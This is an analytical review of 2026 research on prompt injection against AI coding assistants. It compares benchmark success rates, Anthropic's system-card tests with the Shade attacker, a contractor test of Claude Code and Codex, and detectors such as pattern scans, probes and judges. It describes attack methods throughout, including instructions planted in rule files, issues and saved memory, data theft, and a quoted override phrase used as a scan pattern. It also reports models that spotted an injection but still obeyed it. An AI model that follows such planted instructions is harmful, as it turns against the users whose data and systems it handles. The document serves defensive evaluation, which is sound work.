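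The products may not have blocked all of the nearly four-fifths of attacks that failed. Attacks chosen because they worked once will usually work less often the second time, even if nothing else changes, and the paper describes no control group replayed in Mini-SWE-Agent itself. Some attacks may also have failed because the assistant performed poorly in general. GPT-4o mini, for example, completed only 13.6% of the legitimate tasks in Codex CLI.

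A second October study suggests how large the replay effect can be. In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write attacks, along with the files and web pages the attacks needed. They kept only the attacks that succeeded against a trial agent, OpenClaw running DeepSeek V4 Pro. When they later ran the finished benchmark on the same agent and model, 81.3% of one group of attacks and 90.7% of another succeeded. If the attacks in INFUSE were about as repeatable, selection would explain a fall to 80% or 90%, but not to 22%, so the commercial software probably made a real difference.

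### Poisoning the files an assistant reloads

AutoRedClaw focuses on lasting attacks, in which the malicious instruction ends up in files that the assistant reloads each session, such as AGENTS.md or its saved memory. Li and colleagues test the two stages of such an attack separately. For the first stage, they test whether outside content can get the assistant to write a malicious instruction into those files or install a malicious skill. For the second, they start with the instruction already in place and test whether the assistant acts on it during a later task.

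Each product ran with its official default settings. Codex with GPT-5.4 wrote the malicious instruction in 65.0% of cases and acted on one already present in 65.0%. The rates for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.7% and 21.7%. Claude Code also completed fewer of the legitimate tasks, with 56.7% in the writing half of the test and 50.0% in the acting half, compared with 61.7% and 81.7% for Codex.

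The gap between the products is wide, but it could come from the models or the software, since both differ. As a partial check, Li and colleagues also ran OpenClaw with Sonnet 4.5. Attacks succeeded 62.0% and 69.3% of the time, far more often than against Claude Code with the same model, but OpenClaw completed 76.0% and 81.3% of the tasks. Claude Code may therefore resist more attacks partly because it does less.

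The comparison is also uneven. Every percentage for the two coding assistants is a multiple of 1/60, so they were probably tested on about 60 cases in each half, whereas the benchmark has 150. With 60 cases, a rate of 65.0% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 76%.

These rates are for attacks that had already worked on another agent. Of the attacks the language model generated, 20.1% succeeded against the trial agent in the first half and 46.1% in the second, and the researchers discarded the failures. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but the resulting rates give little indication of how often an arbitrary attack would succeed.

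### One model, several benchmarks

| Benchmark | Assistants and models | Permissions | What the researchers planted | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIShellJack, Liu and colleagues | Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with models from mid-2025 | Every command approved automatically | Instructions in rule files | Running a command that serves the attacker's purpose, even in part | 41.1% to 84.1%, by project, editor and model |
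| IssueTrojanBench, Singh and colleagues | Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code, with GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 | "As-deployed" | Requests in issues and linked material | Carrying out the unsafe action | 66.5% overall |
| CIPR, Zhu and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.4 in the main experiment | Everything allowed without approval | Code in test and configuration files | A secret reaches an outside server | 8.6% to 45.5%, by task |
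| INFUSE, Nguyen and colleagues | Mini-SWE-Agent with 19 models | Shell commands run at once, inside a container | Text in files, file names, archives and program output | A model judge decides that the text influenced the assistant's actions or decisions | 3.2% to 41.9%, by model |
| AutoRedClaw, Li and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Each product's defaults | Text in files, web pages and the assistant's saved files | Files or applications end up as the attacker wanted | Codex 65.0%, Claude Code 21.7% to 26.7% |

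Four of these benchmarks tested GPT-5.4. Attacks on it succeeded 73.6% of the time in Codex Desktop on IssueTrojanBench, 65.0% in Codex on AutoRedClaw, between 8.6% and 45.5% in Codex on CIPR, and 12.6% in Mini-SWE-Agent on INFUSE. The result of 1% or less on AgentDojo comes from Li and colleagues, who ran it to show that the older benchmark is no longer difficult for current models. Codex's rates vary too widely across these benchmarks to give it a single rank among coding assistants.

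The attacker's goal probably accounts for much of the spread. Installing a package, as in IssueTrojanBench, takes one ordinary command that an assistant might run anyway. CIPR requires the infected code to run and the secret to reach the server. Scoring adds to the difference, since AIShellJack would count a half-finished theft as a success and CIPR would not. Selection raises AutoRedClaw's rates, and INFUSE's limits on steps and spending can lower its rates, because an assistant that runs out of budget can't finish the attacker's task.

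Comparisons within one benchmark are more useful because most of these choices stay fixed. They suggest that both the model and the software matter, and that neither is consistently more important. In AIShellJack, Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly twice as vulnerable in Cursor as in Copilot. In IssueTrojanBench, the models did nearly all the blocking. A rate reported only for a model such as GPT-5.4, or only for a tool such as Claude Code, is therefore incomplete.

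An assistant can also have a low attack success rate because it gets little done. *RepoGuardBench* therefore measures both successful repairs and resistance to injection on the same tasks. It covers 94 Python repair tasks and four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open models that developers can run on their own machines.

None of the five studies in the table tested GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Fable model, so their rates do not describe the strongest assistants available at the end of 2026. The attacks that worked may still be useful as test cases.

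### Where "over 85%" comes from

Maloyan and Namiot's January 2026 survey reports an even higher figure, with attacks succeeding more than 85% of the time against state-of-the-art defences when the attackers adapt to those defences. People often repeat this figure as the success rate of prompt injection against coding assistants, but it does not mean that 85% of malicious comments or bug reports will take over an assistant.

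The survey's figure and AIShellJack's 84% come from very different conditions. AIShellJack used fixed attacks, tried each one once, and switched off the approval steps. The survey's figure is for adaptive attackers, who may also have had many attempts, so the success rate per attempt could be very low.

Not all of the survey's 78 studies are about coding assistants, and they differ in models, attackers' goals and number of attempts. Some of the underlying evidence is strong, such as the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues. But those attacks targeted particular published defences, and a product may use none of those defences or combine several with permission checks.

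Combining the results of the five benchmarks in the table into one number would be misleading. The mean of AIShellJack's highest rate, the overall rates for IssueTrojanBench and INFUSE, the average of CIPR's four tasks, and AutoRedClaw's rate for Codex is about 52%. That figure does not describe any particular assistant in the studies, and adding a sixth study would change it.

The survey is also too old to describe current products. Its search for studies ended in December 2025, so the 85% figure includes no tests of models released in 2026.

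## What developers and their contractors report about current models

Evidence about newer models comes mostly from the companies that make them. Developers test a model before release and publish the results in a system card, a long report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards report prompt injection results for coding separately and use similar tests across successive models. When the card for Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, VentureBeat presented Anthropic as the only AI developer publishing such numbers.

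In coding tests, the share of attack attempts that succeeded rose from zero against Opus 4.6 to 56.87% against Claude Fable 5.1, a much newer model, mostly because the test changed. Gray Swan strengthened the automated attacker it supplies, and Anthropic began counting answers from an older model that stands in for the new one on some requests.

### Coding attacks in Anthropic's system cards

The attacker, Shade, combines automated search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers to find text that makes a model follow a planted instruction. It gets 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic reports the share of all attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios with at least one success. It then repeats the test after switching on its probes, which scan tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

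All results below are for models that reason at length before acting, which Anthropic calls "thinking." "Fallback" means an older model answered some of the requests.

| System card | Version of Shade | Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0 |
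| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Later | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 | 2.09% | 15 |
| | | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 | 0.41% | 11 |
| Opus 5 | Later | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Fable 5.1 | Later, with fallback | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 | 0.09% | 5 |
| | | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 | 0.39% | 11 |
| | | Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 | 2.42% | 20 |
| | | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 | 2.05% | 18 |
| Fable 5.1 | Strongest, with fallback | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 | 15.76% | 35 |
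| | | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 | 18.21% | 40 |
| | | Fable 5 | 86.87% | 40 | 34.09% | 39 |
| | | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 | 12.80% | 36 |

Opus 4.8 seems to have done worse than the older Opus 4.6, but it probably faced a stronger attacker. Anthropic notes in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Gray Swan had trained this version of Shade against Claude Sonnet 4.6, which does not appear in the February results.

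A change of attacker can produce a jump of that size. In February, Anthropic ran two versions of the Shade attacker against Opus 4.6 in a different setting, where the model operates a computer through its screen. The original version never succeeded when the model used thinking. The stronger version succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts and achieved 78.6% of its goals when given 200 attempts.

These tests, which Anthropic calls adaptive, are only partly so. Gray Swan uses older Claude models as targets when it trains Shade on the 40 scenarios, and Shade gets no further training before it attacks a new model. Shade is therefore tuned to the scenarios but not to the model that Anthropic is scoring. A low attack success rate could mean that the new model resists attacks in general, or only that it no longer has its predecessors' weaknesses.

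### When an older model answers

Anthropic's newest models come with classifiers that screen for dangerous requests about cybersecurity or biology. When the cybersecurity classifier flags a request, the software can pass it to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. Anthropic first included this fallback in the tests reported in the Fable 5.1 card.

The effect on the coding results was large. The rate for Opus 5 rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, although the model was the same. The rate for Sonnet 5, which never fell back to another model, stayed at about 0.3%, so the attacker had probably not changed. Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the valid responses to requests sent to Opus 5, 95% of those to requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 99% of those to requests sent to Fable 5.

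The row for Fable 5 therefore measures Opus 4.8 almost entirely. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Mythos 5 had a rate of 0.45% when Anthropic tested it without fallback. Fable 5's later rate of 9.70% is more than twenty times as high. The Mythos figure is the better measure of how well the model itself resists injection, but a programmer using Fable 5 in a product also gets the fallback.

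The classifier is meant to stop people from misusing a capable model for hacking, but it made prompt injection more dangerous. It may react to the planted attack itself and so send some of the riskiest requests to the model least able to resist the attack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. If those requests were independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its attack success rate would be about 0.8%. But the classifier had let these requests through, and they may differ from the rest in how the attack was written or what it was meant to do, so we can't infer from them how Fable 5.1 would have handled the others.

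### The strongest attacker

Gray Swan also trained a version of Shade for longer and on a wider range of attacks. Its success rate against Opus 5 was 90.93%, compared with 2.68% for the other version, with the same 40 scenarios and number of attempts. Because the attacker changed between the two tests, the higher rate doesn't show that Opus 5 became less safe.

Attacks succeeded less often with Fable 5.1 than with Opus 5, at 56.87%, but Opus 4.8 again answered many of Fable 5.1's requests, about 64% this time. All the successful attacks were in requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and nearly nine in ten attacks on that older model succeeded. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly, whereas some succeeded in requests that Opus 5 and Fable 5 answered themselves. This suggests that Fable 5.1 is more resistant than the other two, although the requests it answered were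 again a selected group.

The probes cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without them. Against Opus 5, the attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios with or without the probes. The probes would therefore be more effective against an attacker with one chance than against one with 200, whom they would mostly delay.

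Anthropic argues that this test gives the attacker more advantages than a real one would have, since outsiders don't know the details of their target and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is reasonable for a programmer's own machine but weaker for a public project that runs an assistant on every new issue, because outsiders can often read the configuration and open another issue after each failure. Anthropic plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding test from now on, so the next cards will probably show higher attack success rates than those from mid-2026, even if the models themselves are no more vulnerable.

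Gray Swan also found that in earlier cards, runs of Claude 5 models marked "without thinking" had mistakenly used thinking because a default setting had changed. Anthropic had reported a rate of 0.41% without thinking in the Opus 5 card. The corrected figure is 3.61%, but it also includes fallback, so the error doesn't account for all of the difference. Thinking seems to matter for Sonnet 5, against which the strongest attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts with thinking and 40.30% without.

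Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the new models to 9 November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of their system card, lists prompt injection among the subjects it covers. Comparing the new models with Fable 5.1 would require the same version of Shade and the same fallback rules, and ideally the same share of requests passed to an older model.

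### Attacks from public competitions

The Shade results in these cards cover only Claude models. To compare models from different developers, Anthropic uses a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI companies. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to plant instructions that leading models will follow. It removes duplicate entries, keeps the attacks that worked on several of those models, and runs them against new models. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making an unwanted payment. The scenarios cover coding, other tool use, and operating a computer through its screen.

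The benchmark measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within one, ten or fifteen attempts. The version used for the Fable 5.1 card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and it produced the following results for three Claude models.

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | Fifteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

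Among models from other developers, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, at 9.2% within fifteen attempts. Most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%.

For coding alone, the benchmark's attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.3% within fifteen attempts. Shade succeeded far more often in its coding scenarios, and even its older form succeeded in 9.26% of single attempts. Competition attacks that worked on other models are evidently a much milder test than an attacker trained on the scenarios. Fallback alone can't explain the gap, because about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs on the benchmark also fell back to Opus 4.8. Fallback made almost no difference on this benchmark, where attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that used it and four of the 5,471 that did not.

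Opus 5's rate within fifteen attempts was 2.0% on an earlier, smaller version of the benchmark, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and 4.8% on the later version. The added scenarios and attacks probably account for some of the increase. Fallback, which Anthropic did not include in the earlier test, may also have contributed.

The earlier version also covered OpenAI's models. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be about 38%, so the model's weaknesses were probably concentrated in certain scenarios. The fifteen-attempt success rate was 30.4% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and don't indicate how it would perform.

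The Fable 5.1 card's comparison between companies is uneven. Claude models ran with their standard classifiers but without probes, while other companies' models ran through their public services, which may or may not have extra safeguards. Anthropic also leaves out models that competitors had attacked directly, since people write attacks to suit the model in front of them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means that every model in the results faced attacks written for some other model. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the same people could succeed after a week spent attacking Fable 5.1.

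An older Gray Swan benchmark offers some evidence that the models have improved. It used 19 scenarios in both the Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 cards, and the chance of at least one successful attack in 100 attempts, with thinking, fell from 21.7% for Opus 4.6 to 4.8% for Mythos 5. But the test had become too easy to separate the best models, and Anthropic replaced it with a newer benchmark in its June 2026 card for Sonnet 5. Single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.1% of the time on the old benchmark and 0.5% on the new one.

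Low attack success rates in coding do not mean low rates in other work. Against Mythos 5 without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded in a browser test, compared with 0.45% of attempts by the attacker Shade in coding. The attackers differed, so part of that gap may not be due to the model. Still, a programmer might ask an assistant to check in a browser that a web page works, and a coding result would be a poor guide to the risk of that task.

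### What the cards leave out

Anthropic's prompt injection results for Fable 5.1 do not include the share of legitimate tasks the model completed, so they can't rule out that it resists attacks by abandoning its work, though nothing suggests that it does.

There is no published false positive rate for the probes either. In February, Anthropic wrote that its new safeguards for browser and computer use had a false positive rate 15 times lower in real traffic than the old ones, but it gave neither rate. That could mean a fall from 15% to 1% or from 0.15% to 0.01%. The difference would matter to a programmer whose assistant reads hundreds of tool results in a session.

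Earlier cards included results from a live bug bounty, in which people directly attacked Anthropic's latest model. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card, and its injection results for Fable 5.1 include none from a bounty. That is a loss because people in a bounty can adjust their attacks to the newest model, which Shade's training does not do.

### The Trajectory Labs test

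The results that drew the most attention in 2026 came from a contractor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The test compared the versions of Claude Code and Codex current on 17 July, using 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic could not see. Each scenario ran ten times. A successful attack would have caused harm such as leaked data, financial fraud or stolen login details.

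The main result concerned auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks each action. Trajectory Labs also tested Codex's Auto-review mode, as well as modes in both products that let the assistant act without such checks.

| Product and mode | Models | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each |
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | The same three | 0.09% on average |
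| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

At 720 runs per model, the percentages for GPT-5.6 Sol correspond to 42 successful injections in Auto-review and 137 in Full Access. The 0.09% for Claude corresponds to two successful injections in the three models' combined 2,160 runs.

Only two attacks succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, so it had almost nothing left to stop, and the fall to zero could easily be chance. The test is better evidence that these models resist this set of attacks than that auto mode adds protection. Auto-review had a much clearer effect for Codex, preventing about two-thirds of the successes in Full Access, even though the final attack success rate was higher than Claude's.

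For each Claude model, zero successful attacks in 720 runs gives a 95% upper bound on the attack success rate of about 0.4% if all the runs were independent, and about 4% if only the 72 scenarios were. The higher figure is more useful to a programmer worried about untried attacks. Combining the three models' results adds little information, since all three faced the same 72 scenarios.

The Codex result calls for the same caution, because the 42 successful attacks in Auto-review could have come from anywhere from five to 42 scenarios. Treating the 72 scenarios as the only independent trials gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 14%. The low end overlaps with Claude's range, but the gap between the two products was larger without permission checks, so they are unlikely to have performed equally well on these attacks.

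Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested. It is unclear which side this favoured. Attacks built for one Claude model might work better on its successors than on an OpenAI model, but Anthropic knows its older models well and may have already fixed the weaknesses that the attacks exploited. Nobody adjusted the attacks to auto mode or to the three models tested.

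Both products used the same browser tools, which Trajectory Labs had made. This keeps the comparison simple but leaves out the safeguards each company builds into its own browser extension. OpenAI's model had higher attack success rates on browser tasks, so the 5.83% may not reflect the risk to a programmer who uses Codex only in a terminal. Trajectory Labs had not tested the new version of Auto-review that OpenAI released the week before Anthropic published its results.

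Anthropic paid for the test and published it in an announcement promoting auto mode. The numbers could still be right, and keeping the scenarios from Anthropic was a sensible precaution, but the comparison would be easier to trust if OpenAI or an independent group had repeated it. Willison wrote that Anthropic was making "big claims" and that he would love to believe it had solved the problem.

Anthropic did record one successful attack in a later browser test, with ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios. The attack succeeded against Fable 5 in auto mode, after the session had fallen back to Opus 4.8. The test used Claude Cowork rather than Claude Code, but both products run auto mode. A rate of one success in 1,100 attempts is well within the range consistent with 0 successes in 720.

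### An attack from outside the set

In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that his own attack worked about 80% of the time against Opus 5 in Claude Code's auto mode (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). The attack was not part of the Trajectory Labs set.

This is consistent with the success rate of zero. Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed collection of attacks succeeded, whereas Rehberger looked for one that would. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks, and auto mode reliably stops all but five. In a test of 72 attacks chosen at random, there is about a 69% chance that none of those five would be included and no attack would succeed. Someone who keeps looking may still find one of the five, and it will work nearly every time.

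Rehberger's 80% figure is just as narrow. It applies to one attack he had already found, so it doesn't mean that auto mode fails against four attacks in five. It also doesn't show how long he had to search for that attack, which would better measure how well auto mode protects against a skilled attacker.

If Anthropic blocks this attack, it would need to test close variants of Rehberger's attack to see whether the fix worked, and preferably let him try again. Rerunning the 72 scenarios would not show this, because the score was already zero before the fix.

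## Detecting injected text in a session and across public sources

The probes Anthropic turns on in its system card tests are one kind of detector for injected text. A detector can check each tool result during a session or search public pages for text that might later reach an assistant. In both cases, nearly all the text is harmless, and some of that harmless text closely resembles an attack. Most of a detector's alarms can therefore be false even if it rarely makes mistakes.

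### Five kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a pattern scan, which searches text for a list of known phrases. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, used 3,963 phrases, such as variants of "ignore your earlier instructions". Their program looked for all the phrases in one pass through each document, which made it fast enough to cover 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It flagged 20,350 pages, and the researchers confirmed injections on 9,676 of them, or about eight per million pages scanned. The other flagged pages, more than half the total, were harmless, although they amounted to only about nine per million scanned. Nobody knows how many injections the scan missed, since an attacker can use other words or another language.

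A hidden-character scan checks each character against a list of characters that are invisible or change the display order of text. It can find text that a human reviewer would miss, but it doesn't interpret that text. It also needs exceptions, because some emoji and ordinary Persian spelling use invisible characters. The marigold comment would pass both scans because it is written in plain, visible English and contains no stock phrase.

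A text classifier is usually a small language model trained on passages labelled as harmless or malicious. It scores a passage, and the software raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A classifier can recognise an attack phrased in new words, but it usually receives only the passage, without the user's request or any record of where the text came from.

A second language model can act as a judge, reading the passage, often with the conversation around it, and deciding whether the text is meant to redirect the assistant. Because it can compare the text with the user's request, it can in principle tell a useful setup note from a planted command. But it is slow. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports around a second per item. At that rate, checking a million tool results one after another would take more than eleven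 days. The judge also has to read the hostile text, which may influence its answer.

Error rates for judges in this role are hard to find. Khodayari and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from 5,200 runs in which 13 models summarised web pages that contained injections. Closed models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs and small open models in 4.8%. Nobody had asked them to look for injections, so a judge given only that task should do better. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

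A probe reads a model's internal activity instead of the text. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, took the numbers that represent a model's internal state at one layer, just before it began its reply. Their probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the latest tool result contains an injection:

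p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the internal state, w and b are values learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The probe takes very little extra computation because the model has already computed h. It does require access to the model's internals, which users of a closed model don't have. Results from Dong and colleagues suggest that these users could run the probe on a small open model instead. When the researchers fed sessions from other models through one such model, Qwen3-8B, its probe detected injections about as well as the other models' own probes did.

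### What the probes had learned

Dong and colleagues tested probes on eight open models of 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, using tasks from all four of AgentDojo's simulated applications. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979 on attacks, tasks and system prompts absent from their training data. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen injected case higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. It isn't an error rate, and it can't be used on its own to choose a threshold or predict how many false alarms will result.

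Kale and Vishwanath showed that this kind of test is also too easy. The clean cases came from before or after the injection in the same sessions, so they differed from the injected cases in their position in the conversation and usually in length. A simple formula that used seven numbers describing position and length, and no information about the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

Kale and Vishwanath then tried harder comparisons on six open models. A "clean twin" was the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" put a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. A third kind of case contained a harmless instruction to a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They also retrained the probes on harmless examples that included clean twins, other moments from clean sessions, and look-alikes. The table shows the median share of each kind of case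 that the probes flagged at the default threshold.

| Probe and test setting | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Attacks in plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, familiar applications | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Retrained, familiar applications | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |
| Standard, new applications | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% |
| Retrained, new applications | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% |

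The standard probe catches nearly every attack mainly because it flags nearly everything at that point in a conversation. Retraining on different examples fixed much of this, and because only the examples changed, the same data also improved a text-only filter. However, the retrained probe did worse in applications absent from its training data, where it missed more than two in five plain-text attacks.

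Kale and Vishwanath also tried a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool results in the applications used for training, which gave a better balance. At that threshold, the retrained probe flagged a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in those applications, and 82% in new ones. The 95% figure may be inflated, because AgentDojo reuses one attacker's account in each application and the probe could have learned to recognise it.

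Neither study tested a coding assistant, and there is little evidence on attackers who try to evade the probe. Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite injections until they worked, and the probes still separated them from clean text almost perfectly in two models. But the rewrites were selected for fooling the agent, not for evading the probes. Kale and Vishwanath did not test adaptive attacks.

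### Harmless text with suspicious words

A text classifier may learn to treat a word such as "ignore" as evidence of an attack if the word appears mostly in the malicious training examples. It may then mistake harmless or wanted text for an attack, an error called over-defence.

*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless sentences on which any alarm is a false one. The researchers looked for words that were much more common in known injections than in ordinary requests, removed unsuitable ones, and had language models write sentences using the rest. A third of the sentences contain one of these trigger words, a third contain two, and a third contain three.

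*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives newer results for several general safety classifiers. Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. The rate rose from 0% to 3.54% for Qwen3Guard and from 0.88% to 2.65% for WildGuard. ShieldGemma and the paper's own classifier, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none.

Those percentages come from very few mistakes. Qwen3Guard's 3.54% is four sentences out of 113, and a perfect score on all 339 would still be compatible with an underlying false positive rate of about 0.9% on sentences like these. A classifier that never flagged anything would also get a perfect score, so a NotInject result means little without the share of attacks the same classifier catches.

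NotInject's sentences are in everyday language with little context. *CAPTURE* (2025) put the same trigger words into longer passages on six subjects, including Python programming, and trained a separate classifier for each of three subjects. Its test and validation sets together contain 171 harmless samples. Kale and Vishwanath's look-alikes extend the idea to tool results in the middle of an agent's session. But all of this text is artificial, and a real repository contains kinds of harmless instructions that none of these sets covers.

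### Instructions are normal in code

Software projects are full of legitimate commands, such as setup steps in READMEs and fixes suggested in error messages, and rule files consist almost entirely of them. A detector trained to find imperative sentences addressed to a machine would therefore flag much of the text that makes a repository usable.

Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text that sets the agent a task its user didn't ask for. By that definition, wording alone can't show whether text is an injection. The "marigold" request is legitimate in the project's rule file but not in a stranger's source file, so a classifier given only the sentence will misclassify one of the two. A judge that is also given the file's path and the user's request could get both right, but only if it has information about who can change each file.

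Pattern scans are especially awkward to use on security projects. A team that builds an injection filter will keep example attacks in its tests, and the scan will raise an alarm whenever the assistant opens them. The team could exclude the test folder from the scan, but then anyone who gets a change accepted there could add an injection that goes undetected. Excluding particular files by their hash would be safer, since any edit would bring the file back under the scan, though someone would have to approve each legitimate change.

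### A million tool results

Suppose a company's assistants read 1,000,000 tool results, of which 100 contain an injection. Its detector catches 95% of injections and has a false positive rate of 1%. It will raise

0.95 × 100 = 95 real alarms

and

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones.

That makes 10,094 alarms, of which fewer than 1% are real. Someone who investigated them in random order would open about 106 for each injection found, and five injections would raise no alarm. The detector's error rates are the same at the company as in the test laboratory, but the proportion of text that contains an injection, known as the base rate, is different.

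| Injections per million items | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 8 | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |

Kale and Vishwanath assume a rate of 10,000 per million when they estimate the workload that probes would create. Khodayari and colleagues found a rate of roughly eight per million among web pages. A coding assistant doesn't open pages at random, so its own rate could be far from either.

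If 100 of every million items contain injections, the false positive rate must be below about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500, for at least half the alarms to be real. To show that a detector is that good, a tester would need to run it on roughly 32,000 independent clean items without a single alarm. NotInject has only 339 sentences, which is far too few. A tester also can't use its results directly in the calculation, because all its sentences are deliberately difficult and most tool results are easier.

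False alarms also add up within a session. If an assistant reads 200 clean tool results and the detector's errors are independent, a 1% false positive rate gives an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, the errors would cluster. A team working on login pages might never see a false alarm, while a team working on AI security would see them all day and probably switch the detector off.

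Companies usually deal with this by layering detectors. A lightweight probe or classifier checks everything, and a slower judge checks only what the first detector flags. The judge reads 10,094 items, which takes under three hours at one second each. If it also catches 95% of injections with a 1% false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain.

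It is optimistic, however, to assume that the probe and the judge make independent errors. A tutorial about prompt injection that triggers the probe may also fool the judge, and an attack worded like a routine setup note could get past both. The second layer will then remove fewer false alarms than the calculation suggests, or lose more real ones. Checking this requires measuring the judge on the items the probe flags, because its error rate on ordinary text is weak evidence of how it performs on them.

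The accuracy a detector needs also depends on what an alarm triggers. If it stops the session, even a few false alarms a day will be a nuisance. Dong and colleagues instead added a short piece of anti-injection reasoning to the start of the model's response whenever the probe's score was high. With this approach, a false alarm only adds a little text, which the user may not notice. On difficult AgentDojo settings, it cut the attack success rate from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B.

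### Counting injections on the web

Surveys of public sources also flag harmless text, but researchers have more time to check each match. In an April 2026 survey of Common Crawl, Google found that most simple pattern matches came from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. The company therefore had its Gemini model judge the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it seemed out of place in the document. People then reviewed the results. Google gave no error rate for Gemini at this step, so it is unclear how many real injections the model discarded before human review.

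Khodayari and colleagues relied on people and fixed rules to check their matches. They grouped near-identical matches, removed tutorials, news articles and quoted code, and checked whether each remaining passage functioned as an instruction to an AI. Besides Common Crawl, they searched two services that scan internet-connected machines. They confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches across all three sources. About half of those confirmed were in HTTP headers, which are fields that a web server sends with a page but browsers don't display. They accepted every header match as genuine because such phrases have no ordinary use there.

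This total includes many instructions to AI systems that are not attacks, such as jokes and notices against AI training. The researchers sorted the instructions by purpose afterwards, and one instruction could have several purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading an AI system's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
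| Revealing that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues label disruption as offensive and protection as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 sites in the survey must fall into both categories, so the distinction is questionable. Many site owners are probably trying to protect their pages by spoiling the output of programs that copy them. For users of coding assistants, the 13 attempts at data theft and 157 attempts to inject commands (a subset of disruption) matter more than the other fifteen thousand or so.

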